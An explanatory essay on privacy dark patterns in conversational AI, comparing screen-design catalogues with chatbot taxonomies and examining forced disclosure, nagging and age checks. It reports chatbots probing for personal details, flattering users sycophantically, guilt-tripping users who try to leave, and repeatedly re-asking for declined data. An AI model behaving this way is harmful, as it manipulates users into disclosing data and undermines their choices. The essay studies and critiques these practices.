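# Privacy dark patterns in conversational AI: what carries over from screen design and what is new

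## What is a privacy dark pattern?

A dark pattern is a design choice that uses deception or pressure to steer users toward something that serves the provider and that they would not otherwise choose. A privacy dark pattern leads people to disclose more personal data than they wanted to, or to let a company keep or use that data in ways they did not want. A familiar example is a pre-ticked box that passes a new customer's phone number to advertisers. Most of what researchers and regulators know about such designs comes from websites and phone apps, where people look at a screen and click. Chatbots gather personal information through conversation instead, and it is not obvious which of the old designs still work there.

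Harry Brignull, a designer with a doctorate in cognitive science, proposed the term "dark pattern" in a blog post in July 2010. Designers already called common mistakes "antipatterns". In *Dark Patterns*, Brignull (2010) wanted a separate term for bad design made carefully, and with a sound grasp of psychology, to trick people. Two of the post's five examples concerned personal data: social networks that made it hard to move content out of public view, and sites that asked for a user's email login to find friends and then sent messages in that user's name. Brignull excluded plain scams and asked for tricks used by otherwise respectable products. In a later book chapter, Deceptive Patterns' *Diving into the world of deception*, Brignull prefers the term "deceptive pattern", as some regulators now do, but the older name remains in use.

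### Two yardsticks for personal data

The usual standard for judging whether a disclosure is excessive is data minimisation, the principle that a service should collect only the data necessary for a stated purpose. A weather app, for example, needs its user's approximate location but not their contacts. The principle is part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, and it works best when the purpose is narrow. An open-ended conversation has no fixed purpose, so it is harder to determine which data is necessary.

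Under contextual integrity, a theory developed by the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum, whether a flow of information is proper depends on the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, rather than on the amount. Those norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and the terms on which it is shared. A patient who describes a symptom to a doctor expects it to reach a specialist but not an employer. The doctor needed the information, so collecting it satisfies minimisation, but sending it to the employer would still violate the norms of the setting.

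### The catalogues

Brignull's list had grown to eleven types by 2018. One was Privacy Zuckering, named after Facebook's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, which meant tricking users into sharing more about themselves than they intended. In *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, Gray, Kou and colleagues (2018) found the list uneven because some names described a general strategy and others a particular kind of content, such as advertising. They gathered 118 examples, mostly from social media, designers' blogs and news sites, and grouped them by what the designer seemed to intend.

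Gray and colleagues sort dark patterns into five families. Nagging interrupts users, often repeatedly, with something other than what they came to do. Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be to discourage people from doing it. Sneaking hides, disguises or delays information that matters to the user. Interface interference makes some options more prominent than others, for instance by greying out a button that still works. Forced action makes users do one thing to get access to another, and Gray and colleagues include Privacy Zuckering in this family.

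Those families cover shopping and games as much as privacy. Two years earlier, Bösch, Erb and colleagues (2016), in *Tales from the Dark Side*, had begun from privacy itself. They took eight recognised strategies for protecting personal data and turned each one round: "minimize" became "maximize", "inform" became "obscure", "control" became "deny". They then described seven patterns they had met on real sites:

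- Privacy Zuckering
- bad defaults
- forced registration
- stipulations hidden in legal language
- "immortal accounts" that users cannot delete
- harvesting of address books
- "shadow" profiles of people who never signed up

Their definition of Privacy Zuckering is narrower than Brignull's. It means privacy settings so complicated that users give up or set them wrongly. In August 2010, for example, Facebook users who wanted the most private configuration had to make dozens of changes across several pages. Brignull's broader sense, getting users to share more than they intended, is more useful for chatbots, which may have few settings that could confuse users.

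Bösch and colleagues also propose reasons why the patterns work. People handle most consent requests with quick, automatic thinking because they lack the motivation, time or knowledge to do otherwise. Some patterns also exploit people's need to belong. For example, in January 2016 Facebook showed users who were about to deactivate their accounts pictures of friends, with the message that each "will miss you".

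Regulators later published their own catalogues. *Shaping Choices in the Digital World* (2019), by France's data protection authority, the CNIL, groups the practices by how they affect a person's data choices: pushing people to share more than is strictly necessary, influencing their consent, adding friction to protective steps, and diverting them from what they set out to do. The CNIL adds that some of these practices may comply with the GDPR, depending on when and how they are used and what data is involved.

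The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, sorts deceptive design patterns on social media into six groups in its *Guidelines 03/2022 on Deceptive design patterns in social media platform interfaces* (2023). "Overloading" buries users in requests or options, and "skipping" leads them to forget about data protection. "Stirring" plays on emotions or uses visual nudges. "Obstructing" blocks people who try to inform themselves or manage their data. A "fickle" interface is too inconsistent to navigate, and one that leaves users "in the dark" hides information or controls.

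### Five patterns in detail

Five patterns recur across these lists under varying names, and they are the ones most worth following from the screen into the chat.

Forced disclosure requires users to hand over personal data to get a service or an answer that does not need it. In February 2016, the question-and-answer site Quora would load a page for a visitor and then cover it with a pop-up that required registration, even for someone who wanted to read one answer once. Bösch and colleagues, who recorded the case, do not consider it a dark pattern for a social network to require an account, because it cannot work without them.

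As a privacy dark pattern, nagging means repeating a request after the user has ignored or declined it. Gray and colleagues describe a prompt in which Google asked to collect anonymous location data at any time, even with no app running. Users could agree or disagree, but the checkbox to stop the prompt from reappearing was much smaller than either button. According to the EDPB, people who must refuse every time they use a service are likely to tire and give in.

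Bundled consent is one agreement that covers separate uses of data, so the user cannot refuse one without refusing them all. The EDPB gives the example of a social network's sign-up page that requires new users to accept the terms and the whole privacy policy, including every use of data in it, to get an account.

A misleading purpose is a false or partial account of why a company wants data or what it will do with it. *Dark Patterns* (Narayanan et al., 2020) describes how Facebook asked users for phone numbers for two-factor authentication, then used the numbers to target advertising. In such a case, the stated reason can be true, but the company deceives users by not mentioning the other use.

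Obstruction, applied to privacy, makes it needlessly hard to refuse, delete, withdraw consent or complain. In February 2016, Bösch and colleagues looked at a directory of 474 online services. Seventy-five offered no way to delete an account, 100 made users contact customer support to do it, and another 31 added extra steps. Together these made up 43% of the directory, but volunteers ran it and chose the entries, so the figure does not describe the web as a whole.

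The table gives the nearest equivalent of each pattern in the four catalogues. The match is often loose.

| Pattern | Gray and colleagues | Bösch and colleagues | CNIL | EDPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced disclosure | Forced action | Forced registration | Impenetrable wall | No separate type |
| Nagging | Nagging | No equivalent | Repetitive incentive | Continuous prompting |
| Bundled consent | No separate family | Hidden legalese stipulations | No separate type | A ground for invalid consent, not a listed pattern |
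| Misleading purpose | Sneaking | Address book leeching | Safety blackmail | Ambiguous wording or information |
| Obstruction | Obstruction | Immortal accounts | Obfuscating settings | Obstructing |

Bundled consent fits worst, probably because it began as a legal idea about what makes an agreement valid and not as a designer's trick.

### What screen patterns do to people

Dark patterns were common well before chatbots were. Di Geronimo, Braz, Palomba and colleagues (2020), in *UI Dark Patterns and Where to Find Them*, examined 240 popular mobile apps and found at least one dark pattern in 95% of them. This count doesn't show whether the patterns change what people do, so researchers have relied on experiments to test that. In the best known of these, Luguri and Strahilevitz compared how many people signed up for a dubious service when the screens were neutral and when they contained dark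 patterns. According to Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, mild patterns more than doubled the likelihood of signing up and often went unnoticed, while aggressive ones provoked backlash and distrust. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild patterns, although vulnerability was high among participants generally.

The doubling was in sign-ups, not disclosures, so it doesn't measure exactly how design affects the sharing of personal data. Work by Knijnenburg and colleagues, cited by Bösch and colleagues, is closer to privacy. It looks at browsers that fill in web forms with stored details. People left the automatic entries in place and so gave away information without much thought. They gave away less when they could control which forms the browser filled in. In both cases, the effective design let users proceed without stopping to think, and a polite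 question in a chat window is quite similar.

### How a chatbot is put together

A chatbot has several parts, and the provider makes choices about each, though it looks like a single thing to the user.

Conversational AI is built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict which word is likely to come next. It writes a reply by making that prediction over and over. The process involves some chance, so the same question can get different replies.

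Before the user's first message, the provider usually gives the model a system prompt, which contains instructions that the user normally never sees. These may set a name, a tone, topics to avoid or a goal. For example, one line telling the model to find out the user's age and employer could lead it to ask about them in conversation after conversation, with no change to the screen.

Developers also train the model to produce replies that people like. In a common version of the method, human raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers adjust the chatbot's model so that its replies score higher. This makes chatbots more helpful and pleasant, but it also has drawbacks. Shi and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them more sycophantic, meaning quicker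 to agree with or flatter the user. It also made them less reliable, especially with users who expressed vulnerability. Training of this kind can affect how freely people talk to a chatbot even if nobody intends it as a trick.

Within one conversation, the model works from the text so far. Many products also save details or past chats and add the relevant ones to the model's input in a later session, so a remark about an illness in March can affect an answer about job applications in June. This stored memory strains contextual integrity even if no outsider sees the data, because the remark has moved from one setting to another. The provider may also keep its own records of the conversations, and deleting an item from the chatbot's memory may not delete it from those records.

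The app around all this is ordinary software, with an account page, consent notices, privacy settings and a delete button. Every screen pattern in the older catalogues can appear in it unchanged.

### Patterns in screens and patterns in words

A chatbot product can therefore contain two kinds of privacy dark pattern. One is in the app's screens, such as a setting that shares conversations for training unless the user finds the switch. The other is in the words the model produces, such as when a chatbot keeps asking where the user lives after the user has changed the subject. The EDPB makes a similar-sounding distinction between "interface-based" patterns, which concern how a service displays its content, and "content-based" patterns, which concern the wording. But the EDPB had in mind the text of buttons and notices, which a person writes and which stays the same until someone edits it.

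The model generates new wording for each user. An investigator can photograph a consent screen and be fairly confident that other users saw the same one. A single troubling reply proves much less, since it might come from the system prompt, training, the user's own messages, or chance. One reply also may not show the whole pattern. Shi and colleagues point out that memory and long exchanges let small nudges build up over time.

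Intent is a harder problem, because Brignull's original idea assumed a designer who meant to trick users. Gray and colleagues had already asked whether a screen design that nobody intended as a trick could later become a dark pattern. With a language model, that is an everyday possibility. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights organisation in Washington, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) judge patterns from the user's perspective, whether or not anyone intended them. Shi and colleagues take a similar approach. One could object that the term would then cover any unfortunately worded sentence. Joshi and colleagues partly answer this by noting that the patterns differ between platforms, which there would be less reason to expect if they were only accidents of the technology. The provider's choices about training, prompts and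 memory therefore remain open to criticism even when nobody chose the particular words.

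## How have researchers carried the catalogue over to chatbots?

### Voice assistants and talking apps

Researchers looked for dark patterns in home robots before they turned to chatbots, but their work on voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, which have no buttons to shrink or grey out, is a closer precedent. In *Exploring Deceptive Design Patterns in Voice Interfaces* (Owens, Gunawan and colleagues, 2022), three of the researchers brainstormed examples of deception by voice and derived six properties of spoken interfaces from them. The whole team then wrote spoken examples of the eighteen patterns on the CNIL's list and judged whether each pattern would be more or less deceptive by voice than on a screen.

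Three of the six properties apply to chatbots with little change. A voice assistant is often only one way into a service, so a company can let people do something by voice and send them elsewhere to undo it. The team found that a new user could join Amazon Prime by speaking to an Echo Dot but had to visit the website to cancel. People also can't see which commands exist. And because Alexa by default used the same voice for Amazon's features and other companies' apps, users could give information to a third party while believing they were talking to Amazon.

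The rest have more to do with sound. Listeners hear options one after another and may have to start again if they change their minds, which can rush a decision about consent. A smart speaker also reaches people in the room who never chose to use it. Volume and tone can emphasise an option, as font size and colour do on a screen. An assistant could present the option that collects the most data loudly and clearly and hurry through the alternative.

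Owens and colleagues then asked 93 American smart-speaker users to judge short exchanges, half of which the team considered deceptive. Participants called the deceptive ones problematic in 41% of ratings and the others in 8%. In one pair, the assistant answered a request to cancel a membership in the same words, but one version gave the cancelling instructions more quietly. About 38% of participants objected to the quieter version and 25% to the other. Only 20 to 25 people rated each, so the gap may be due to chance, and ratings don't show what people would do. In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues later found that the effectiveness of deceptive voice patterns varied significantly with the voice and the scenario, so knowing which pattern is present doesn't help much in predicting how strongly it will work.

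Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2023), in *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, looked beyond speech to anything that addresses users as a person would, including phone notifications and self-checkout machines. They surveyed 80 smartphone users, then had 11 of them keep a week-long diary of notifications that bothered them and take part in interviews and workshops. From the complaints they identified four manipulative tactics:

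- playing on emotions, for example with a message that the app will miss the user (21% of those surveyed described something of this kind)
- being pushy (26%)
- "mothering", or fussing over users like a parent (8%)
- being passive-aggressive (6%)

Alberts and colleagues call these social dark patterns. They rely on people's habit of responding to social cues, which persists even when people know they are dealing with a machine. All the participants knew a person had scripted the messages. Most of their examples were attempts to get them to open an app or finish a task, so the study is only indirectly about privacy. But Alberts and colleagues consider emotional appeals more objectionable when an interface seeks consent from someone reluctant to give it, and requests for personal data often do this.

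### Filtering the published lists

The two main chatbot taxonomies, both from 2026, used different methods. Joshi and colleagues, at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), worked deductively, starting with dark patterns that researchers had already described in other technologies and keeping those that could apply to a chatbot. They then worked out what form each might take, looked for early examples in current products, and sorted the resulting 37 patterns into five groups: data and memory, misleading information, prolonged engagement, false emotional connection, and spending.

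The data and memory group has nine patterns. The last column of the table, which is not part of CDT's taxonomy, shows whether each pattern works mainly through the app around the model or through the words the model produces.

| Pattern | What it means in a chatbot | Older source CDT names | Where it mainly works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default Sharing | The company stores or shares all chats unless the user acts | None | App |
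| Disguised Data Collection | The company collects data to "improve services" but also builds profiles with it | None | App |
| Privacy Zuckering | The chatbot prompts users to share more than they intended | Brignull | Words |
| Just Between You and Us | The chatbot implies that a chat is private when the company can see and use it | CNIL | Words |
| Personal Information Public | The service exposes private data to others without clear consent | None | App |
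| Coercion | Users must give data or complete a task to get access | Conti and Sobiesk | App |
| Safety Blackmail | The chatbot asks for extra data when the user is under pressure | CNIL | Words |
| Address Book Leeching | The service gathers contacts or social connections without consent | None | App |
| Difficult to Delete | The service makes it hard to remove an account or its data | Bösch and colleagues | App |

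CDT credits older sources for five of the nine patterns. The least familiar of these sources is a 2010 paper on malicious interface design by Gregory Conti and Edward Sobiesk, the source of Coercion. CDT credits no source for Address Book Leeching, although Bösch and colleagues had used the same name ten years earlier.

Six of the nine work mainly through the app, where the older catalogues already apply. This is partly because a search that starts from published patterns will mostly find things designers already do on screens, though Joshi and colleagues also included behaviour specific to language models, such as sycophancy. Some patterns outside the nine also affect privacy. "Bad Defaults", which includes training on users' chats unless they opt out, is in the group on misleading information. "Cuteness of Companions", which can encourage people to share emotional and personal details,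 is in the group on emotional connection.

The 37 patterns are those that could occur in chatbots, including some that nobody has yet observed there. Joshi and colleagues had no evidence, for example, that companies were timing advertisements to moments when users were vulnerable. Some of their examples come from press reports and others from their own exploratory prompts. They call the examples "indicative" and don't claim that anyone else could reproduce them, because a model's replies vary between sessions and over time.

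Luria, one of the CDT researchers, said in 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* that dark patterns were common and shaped how people used all the major chatbots. That may be true, but a taxonomy can't establish it. To measure how common a pattern is, researchers would need to sample many conversations and count how often it appears.

### Starting from incidents

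Shi and colleagues also began with the literature, including the older catalogues and DarkBench, a set of tests for manipulative behaviour in language models. They then checked their provisional list against 482 incidents labelled "LLM" (large language model) or "chatbot" from two public databases of harm involving AI. Several researchers matched each incident to the list, and when an incident didn't fit, they revised a type, merged it with another or added a new one. They added a type only when several incidents from different sources had the same structure and the group agreed that the existing list didn't capture it.

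This process produced eleven types in five categories. Six of the eleven came from the incidents, including both of the types that concern privacy.

In "unprompted intimacy probing", the model raises personal or emotional subjects that the user hasn't mentioned. This may seem friendly, but it can draw out sensitive information. Shi and colleagues based the type on online posts about assistants that suddenly asked if they could ask a question, then brought up names, relationships or mental health. In "behavioral profiling via dialogue", the model infers a user's beliefs or preferences over a long conversation. The profile may influence later answers, recommendations or training without the user knowing.

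The evidence for the second type is weaker. Shi and colleagues drew it from investigations and lawsuits over companies' large-scale reuse of voice recordings or platform data to train or personalise models. In those cases, companies decided how to use data they already had, whereas the definition describes inferences from a conversation. Such profiling may well happen, but the cases don't demonstrate it.

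Shi and colleagues relate both types to Privacy Zuckering. In their view, a conversation differs because it can adapt to the user and draw out sensitive details gradually, while a screen makes a fixed request. Some of their other comparisons are looser. For instance, they link flattery to confirmshaming, in which a screen makes people feel bad about declining, arguing that praise can exert a similar pressure.

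Incident databases probably overrepresent dramatic failures, because a case enters only if someone notices and reports it. A mild question that thousands of people answer without much thought is unlikely to appear. Shi and colleagues wanted a varied set of realistic cases for a user study, and they say they weren't trying to build a complete taxonomy.

The overlap between the two lists isn't independent confirmation, because Joshi and colleagues cite Shi and colleagues on sycophancy and on confident false statements. Comparing their methods is more useful. The list Shi and colleagues had built from the literature included neither of their privacy types. CDT's broad version of Privacy Zuckering would cover an intrusive personal question, but not the fact that the user had never raised the subject.

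### Relationships and training data

Two papers from a workshop at CHI 2026, the main academic conference on human–computer interaction, move further from the screen. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, describe designs that exploit people's impulse to form and look after relationships. They drew on interviews and diaries from people with AI romantic partners, the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's test conversations on the companion site Character.AI. They found seven patterns:

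- baiting users into arguments
- isolating them from other people
- manufacturing intimacy
- endlessly coaxing them to continue
- soliciting care for the chatbot
- offering excessive validation
- gaslighting, or making users doubt their own judgement

Hiniker and colleagues link two of these directly to privacy. Someone whom a chatbot has isolated from friends may feel a need to confide in it more. Manufactured intimacy can lead users to disclose increasingly sensitive information, for example when a chatbot treats an ordinary remark as a brave confession and then welcomes it. Hiniker and colleagues present the seven patterns as a starting set for others to extend. Participants in the romance study chose which chat excerpts to share, so the excerpts can show that a pattern exists but not how often it occurs.

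The other paper, by Zinke-Wehlmann, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, reviews 28 studies and argues that dark patterns are moving from fixed interface elements into dialogue and, at a deeper level, into training data and the goals that developers train models to meet. Zinke-Wehlmann selected and coded the studies alone, and nobody checked those judgements, so the review is more useful as an overview of the field than as a source of measurements.

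### What replaces the button

In a plain-text conversation, a provider can use wording, order, timing and default behaviour to get effects similar to those of visual dark patterns. Visual tricks such as a bright button next to a grey one, small print and pre-ticked boxes are available only in the app around the conversation.

In chatbots, wording replaces colour and size as the way to steer users. Shi and colleagues point to emotional language, a confident tone, praise and repeated follow-up questions as cues that can affect how people respond. For example, a chatbot might make uploading a full medical report sound much better than the alternative by describing it as the way to get a proper answer, and mentioning only briefly that a general answer is also possible.

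Order works in a similar way. In one scenario by Owens and colleagues, a user asks a voice assistant to open a weather app. The assistant says it can give the forecast itself and asks whether the user really wants the app. A chatbot could likewise ask for personal details before it answers, while the user still needs something from it. Order probably matters less in writing than in speech, because readers can scroll back and compare.

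Timing may be the bigger change. On a website, Safety Blackmail might mean asking for a postal address just after someone has reset a password, when they are already worried about security. A conversation offers many more moments like that, because people tell chatbots about their worries. Unlike a fixed form, a chatbot can ask for data right after a user mentions a frightening test result.

In chatbots, default behaviour takes the place of the pre-ticked box. Hiniker and colleagues found that general-purpose chatbots often praised a request, answered it and then asked a question that would keep the conversation going. A user can tell a chatbot to stop doing this, but first has to realise that it could behave differently, whereas a pre-ticked box at least shows that there is a choice. Some participants in the study by Owens and colleagues didn't seem to consider that the voice assistant could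 have been designed differently.

The change also helps users in some ways. A chatbot user can refuse, change the subject or ask why the information is necessary, while a pop-up accepts only the answers its designer included. Owens and colleagues also suggest that people may pay more attention when they hear one thing at a time than when they face a cluttered screen. Luria told 404 Media that some patterns are almost identical in chatbots and others have changed form, which makes them harder to spot. The endless scroll of social media, for example, has become a suggested next step after every answer.

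### Patterns that nobody designed

Luguri and Strahilevitz, like Brignull, assumed that dark patterns are deliberate, and defined them as interfaces whose designers "knowingly confuse users" or manipulate them. Both chatbot taxonomies drop the requirement of intent and include behaviour that emerges from training.

There are good reasons to think such behaviour exists. Zinke-Wehlmann cites Carroll and colleagues, who argue that a model can learn to manipulate because its training rewards a result such as longer engagement, or because it imitates manipulative text in its training data. Zinke-Wehlmann also reviews an experiment by Krauß and colleagues in which people used neutral prompts to have ChatGPT build websites. The sites consistently contained at least one deceptive design, such as an opt-out that was hard to see, and ChatGPT gave no warning. The experiment concerned web pages, not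 conversation, but it shows that a model can reproduce dark patterns that nobody requested.

One reason to judge dark patterns by their effect is that users lose the same privacy whether or not anyone planned it. Another is that intent is hard to prove. Shi and colleagues point out that outsiders often can't tell whether a behaviour was designed or emerged, because the training data and the model's workings are opaque. A definition that required proof of intent would exclude many cases for lack of evidence, and it would give providers a reason not to investigate their own products. Before this work on chatbots, Owens and colleagues had already included accidental effects in their account of voice interfaces.

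The objection that the term then becomes too broad has some force. Alberts and colleagues point out that under broad definitions, even a well-meant reminder to eat healthily can count as a dark pattern if it shames people. Their own definition doesn't depend on intention either, but they keep a separate category, anti-patterns, for designs that upset users through oversight. One of their examples is an interface that obviously fakes understanding or concern. CDT's list of 37 dark patterns later included "Obviously Faking Capacities", with Alberts and colleagues as a source. The list also includes hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, although Joshi and colleagues accept that these may be a technical fault. A false date in a history answer misleads the user, but it is hard to see how the provider benefits.

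Shi and colleagues write in one place that their definition preserves the traditional focus on manipulative intent, but in another that it is agnostic about what developers intended. The second description fits their method better. Their most useful reply to the objection is that these patterns are defined by predictable steering away from what the user wants. A chatbot that regularly asks for an employer's name when someone wants help with a spreadsheet formula would therefore qualify, at least if the provider benefits from having the name, but a single clumsy question would not.

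Defining a dark pattern by those two conditions, predictable steering and a benefit to the provider, keeps most of the term's meaning without requiring proof of intent. The term would still cover persistent requests for unnecessary data but would exclude most hallucinations. Intent would still matter for blame. A provider that discovers such a pattern in its model and doesn't correct it has chosen to keep it, even if the pattern began as an accident of training.

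Judging by effect still requires someone to decide what the effect is. Zinke-Wehlmann notes that the same feature can seem deceptive to one person and not to another, depending on what they expect. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with Privacy Zuckering, since a chatbot may need to ask a follow-up question to give a better answer. With personal data, investigators can at least compare what the chatbot asked for with what the task required. That comparison is simple when the user wants a spreadsheet formula, but almost any personal detail might be relevant to advice about a marriage.

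## Can a chatbot force disclosure or wear users down by asking again?

Forced disclosure and nagging rely more on pressure than on deception. Users can see that a company wants something they would rather not give, but if they refuse, they get no answer or are asked again. A chatbot can apply both kinds of pressure in ordinary, helpful-sounding sentences, which makes them harder to recognise than in screen design.

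### No answer without the data

Forced disclosure can be hard or soft. In the hard form, the service doesn't answer until the user creates an account or provides an email address, phone number or identity document. In the soft form, the chatbot gives a limited answer and promises a fuller one in return for personal details.

Forced disclosure usually happens in the app around the model, where it works like Quora's registration wall. A shop's support chatbot can reasonably ask for an order number before it traces a parcel. If it demands an email address before it will explain the returns policy, it is collecting data that the answer doesn't need. Researchers seem to have recorded few such cases in customer service. Joshi and colleagues class one ChatGPT case as coercion. A researcher turned off the "data consent" option and lost two years of work because the system deleted the chat history.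 This is closer to obstruction, since OpenAI hadn't asked for anything new and the user was penalized for withdrawing data.

A model can also make disclosure a condition of help by saying so in its reply. *The Scenic Route to Deception* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which Clara asks a navigation app for the fastest way home. The app's AI agent replies that it needs her health data and contact list to find one, and withholds the route until she agrees. Finding a route requires neither, but Clara may have no way to verify that. She could at least try another map app, but someone who wants advice about a difficult boss has no standard answer to help them judge whether the data is needed.

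A real exchange from 2023 had a similar structure. In *User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI*, Gumusel, Zhou and Sanfilippo (2024) had 13 volunteers talk to ChatGPT and Meta's Blenderbot, then interviewed them. One participant asked Blenderbot to draft a message that would persuade his boss to give him a raise. Blenderbot instead asked for an email ID and password, apparently to get into the boss's mailbox. The participant later said he had held back because he worried the chatbot might call his boss.

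This was probably a malfunction in a weak model, and a single odd reply doesn't show predictable steering. Many complaints about chatbots have similarly ordinary causes. For *In Search of Dark Patterns in Chatbots*, Traubinger, Heil and colleagues (2023) collected 69 complaints from the web. They found some established dark patterns, but most of the bad experiences came from defects, high expectations or unintuitive design.

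### A thin answer and a promise

The soft form of forced disclosure is specific to dialogue. A web form marks its mandatory fields with asterisks and can't be submitted until they are filled in, so anyone can see what the company requires and compare it with the stated purpose. When a chatbot writes "I could give you much better advice if I knew more about your health", nothing is marked as mandatory. A user who declines still gets an answer, but can't tell whether it is the best one available without the data or a deliberately short one.

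Users can't easily find out whether a chatbot really needs the details it asks for. Replies vary by chance, so asking again in a new chat doesn't settle the matter. Users could ask the chatbot directly, but its answer would also be generated text and may not reflect how the provider set up the system.

Many requests for more information are reasonable. When Joshi and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Claude about furniture for a feng shui design, both asked for the room's dimensions, and the follow-up questions also covered existing furniture and budget. In another test, ChatGPT answered a question about understanding lab results and then offered to interpret the user's own report. Joshi and colleagues treat this as an example of Safety Blackmail, but it is weak evidence of pressure because ChatGPT had already answered the question and suggested leaving out the user's name and ID number.

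Teasers are better evidence that chatbots sometimes hold material back. Joshi and colleagues reproduce a ChatGPT reply that ended with "If you want, I'll tell you what it is" when it could have included the information. The user only had to send another message to get it, but a provider could require a personal detail in the same way.

Some products openly offer a service in exchange for personal data. Scientific American's *OpenAI Would Like You to Share Your Health Data* describes a ChatGPT feature that accepts medical records, test results and data from health apps. In return, OpenAI says, users can expect more personalised meal planning, nutrition advice and explanations of lab tests. An optional feature with a stated purpose isn't forced disclosure, but users may still find it hard to judge what they gain by sharing their data. A columnist whose article appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer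 (2026) gave ChatGPT access to 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, asked it to grade his cardiac health and got an F. He couldn't tell from the grade alone whether a month of data would have produced the same result.

In clear cases, comparing what a chatbot asks for with what the task requires shows whether the request is justified. A child's weight can change the safe dose of a medicine, for example, so a chatbot should ask for it before suggesting one. Soft forced disclosure begins when the chatbot withholds an answer it could have given without the data. When a detail would help only a little, such as a furniture budget, the chatbot can give a general answer first and then offer to refine it, so the user can stop without sharing the detail.

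### Age checks

Age checks are hard to judge because the demand for personal information may be justified. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*, OpenAI announced its checks after a wave of stories and lawsuits accusing chatbots of playing a role in teenagers' suicides. The company called the possible ID requirement "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff".

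OpenAI said in *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) that it was introducing software on ChatGPT's consumer plans to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the software may consider the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. It can treat someone as a teenager even if they gave an adult's date of birth when they signed up.

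Adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers get a version that limits content such as graphic violence and romantic roleplay. To leave it, they must prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the ID or selfie.

Users who refuse verification can normally keep their accounts with the teen protections on, so they lose part of the service. Some may receive a separate notice requiring verification, sometimes by a deadline, which is the hard form of forced disclosure.

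Whether this is a dark pattern depends on whether the service needs the data. A company that wants to keep sexual roleplay away from children needs some evidence of age, and anyone can type a false birthday. It doesn't need to keep images of a user's face or passport, and using Persona avoids that, although a date of birth still reveals more than "over 18" would. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* raises the stronger objection that adults have to hand over more personal details to correct the company's mistake. How serious this is depends on how often the software gets ages wrong. The company admits on its help page that age prediction is "not perfect" but gives no error rate there.

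OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once they verify it, so someone who dislikes software examining their activity for signs of age may be able to end it by showing Persona their face or an ID. That is a real loss of privacy, but OpenAI explains the reason and usually leaves the basic service open to people who refuse. The check would become a privacy dark pattern if either company used the images for something else, or if OpenAI made the software so cautious that large numbers of adults had to verify their age without good reason.

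### When the question comes back

Nagging on a screen is fairly easy to document because the same request appears repeatedly. HallOfShame.Design's *TikTok* (2024) describes an app that kept asking for access to contacts and notifications after the user had repeatedly declined. Canada's privacy commissioner, the OPC, found nagging on 15% of websites and mobile apps, and on 30% during account registration and deletion. It advises companies not to keep asking for more personal information than they need, especially after someone has said no.

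A chatbot can seek the same fact through different questions. Suppose a user wants a week of dinner ideas and ignores a question about where they work. A few turns later the chatbot asks about their commute, then whether their office has a kitchen, and the next day what kind of company it is. Each question sounds plausible, and a screenshot of any one would look harmless. A language model can generate and personalise manipulation in real time, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026), so the chatbot can base its next attempt on whatever the user has just said.

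Repeating a question isn't always pressure, since the user may have overlooked or misunderstood it. But if a user has said they would rather not name their employer, another attempt to find out is nagging, however politely the chatbot phrases it.

Voice assistants raised a similar problem earlier. When Owens and colleagues asked 93 smart-speaker users whether an assistant had ever tried to trick, manipulate or deceive them, 22 said yes. Their reasons included unwanted suggestions and requests. One had switched Alexa to "brief mode", but it kept adding "by the way" suggestions to its answers. Another couldn't close an app without responding to its subscription offer, and felt "forced to answer someone's pestering". Alexa asked a third user to let it build a profile from their voice, and they wondered whether this was a way to get consent for Amazon to store all their requests.

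Most of these complaints were about products and subscriptions, and some participants ignored the suggestions. The brief-mode case is still instructive because the suggestions continued after the user had stated a preference.

In a study by De Freitas and colleagues, cited by Joshi and colleagues, companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI used guilt or fear of missing out to discourage users from leaving in 37% of the conversations they tried to end. These tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. They were meant to prolong conversations, not collect data, so the figures don't measure disclosure. But the findings show that a chatbot can respond to "no" with emotional pressure, and that this can work.

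### Whether a refusal lasts

If a chatbot repeats a request a few turns after the user refuses, the cause is more likely its instructions or training than missing information, since the refusal is normally still in the model's input. For example, its system prompt might include an instruction to get the user's email address but none for what to do if the user declines.

Whether a chatbot repeats a question in later conversations depends on what the provider stores. A chatbot without memory may ask every session because it has no record of the user's refusal. One with memory could save a note that the user doesn't want to discuss their location, and leave the subject alone. It could also save only the fact that the location is missing and ask again when the subject next comes up, which would help the provider get around the refusal.

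ChatGPT saves chats by default, as Joshi and colleagues note, so a record of the refusal will often exist. There seems to be no published test of whether chatbots use such records to stop asking. Remembering a refusal also slightly reduces privacy, because a note that someone won't discuss their health is itself personal information.

### Ten requests

Repeated requests might succeed even when each one is likely to fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot asks for a user's phone number ten times, each request has a 0.1 probability of success, and earlier requests don't affect later ones. The probability that the user refuses all ten is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the probability that at least one request succeeds is about 0.65. Refusing doesn't prevent the chatbot from asking again, but once the user gives the company the number, they can't take it back.

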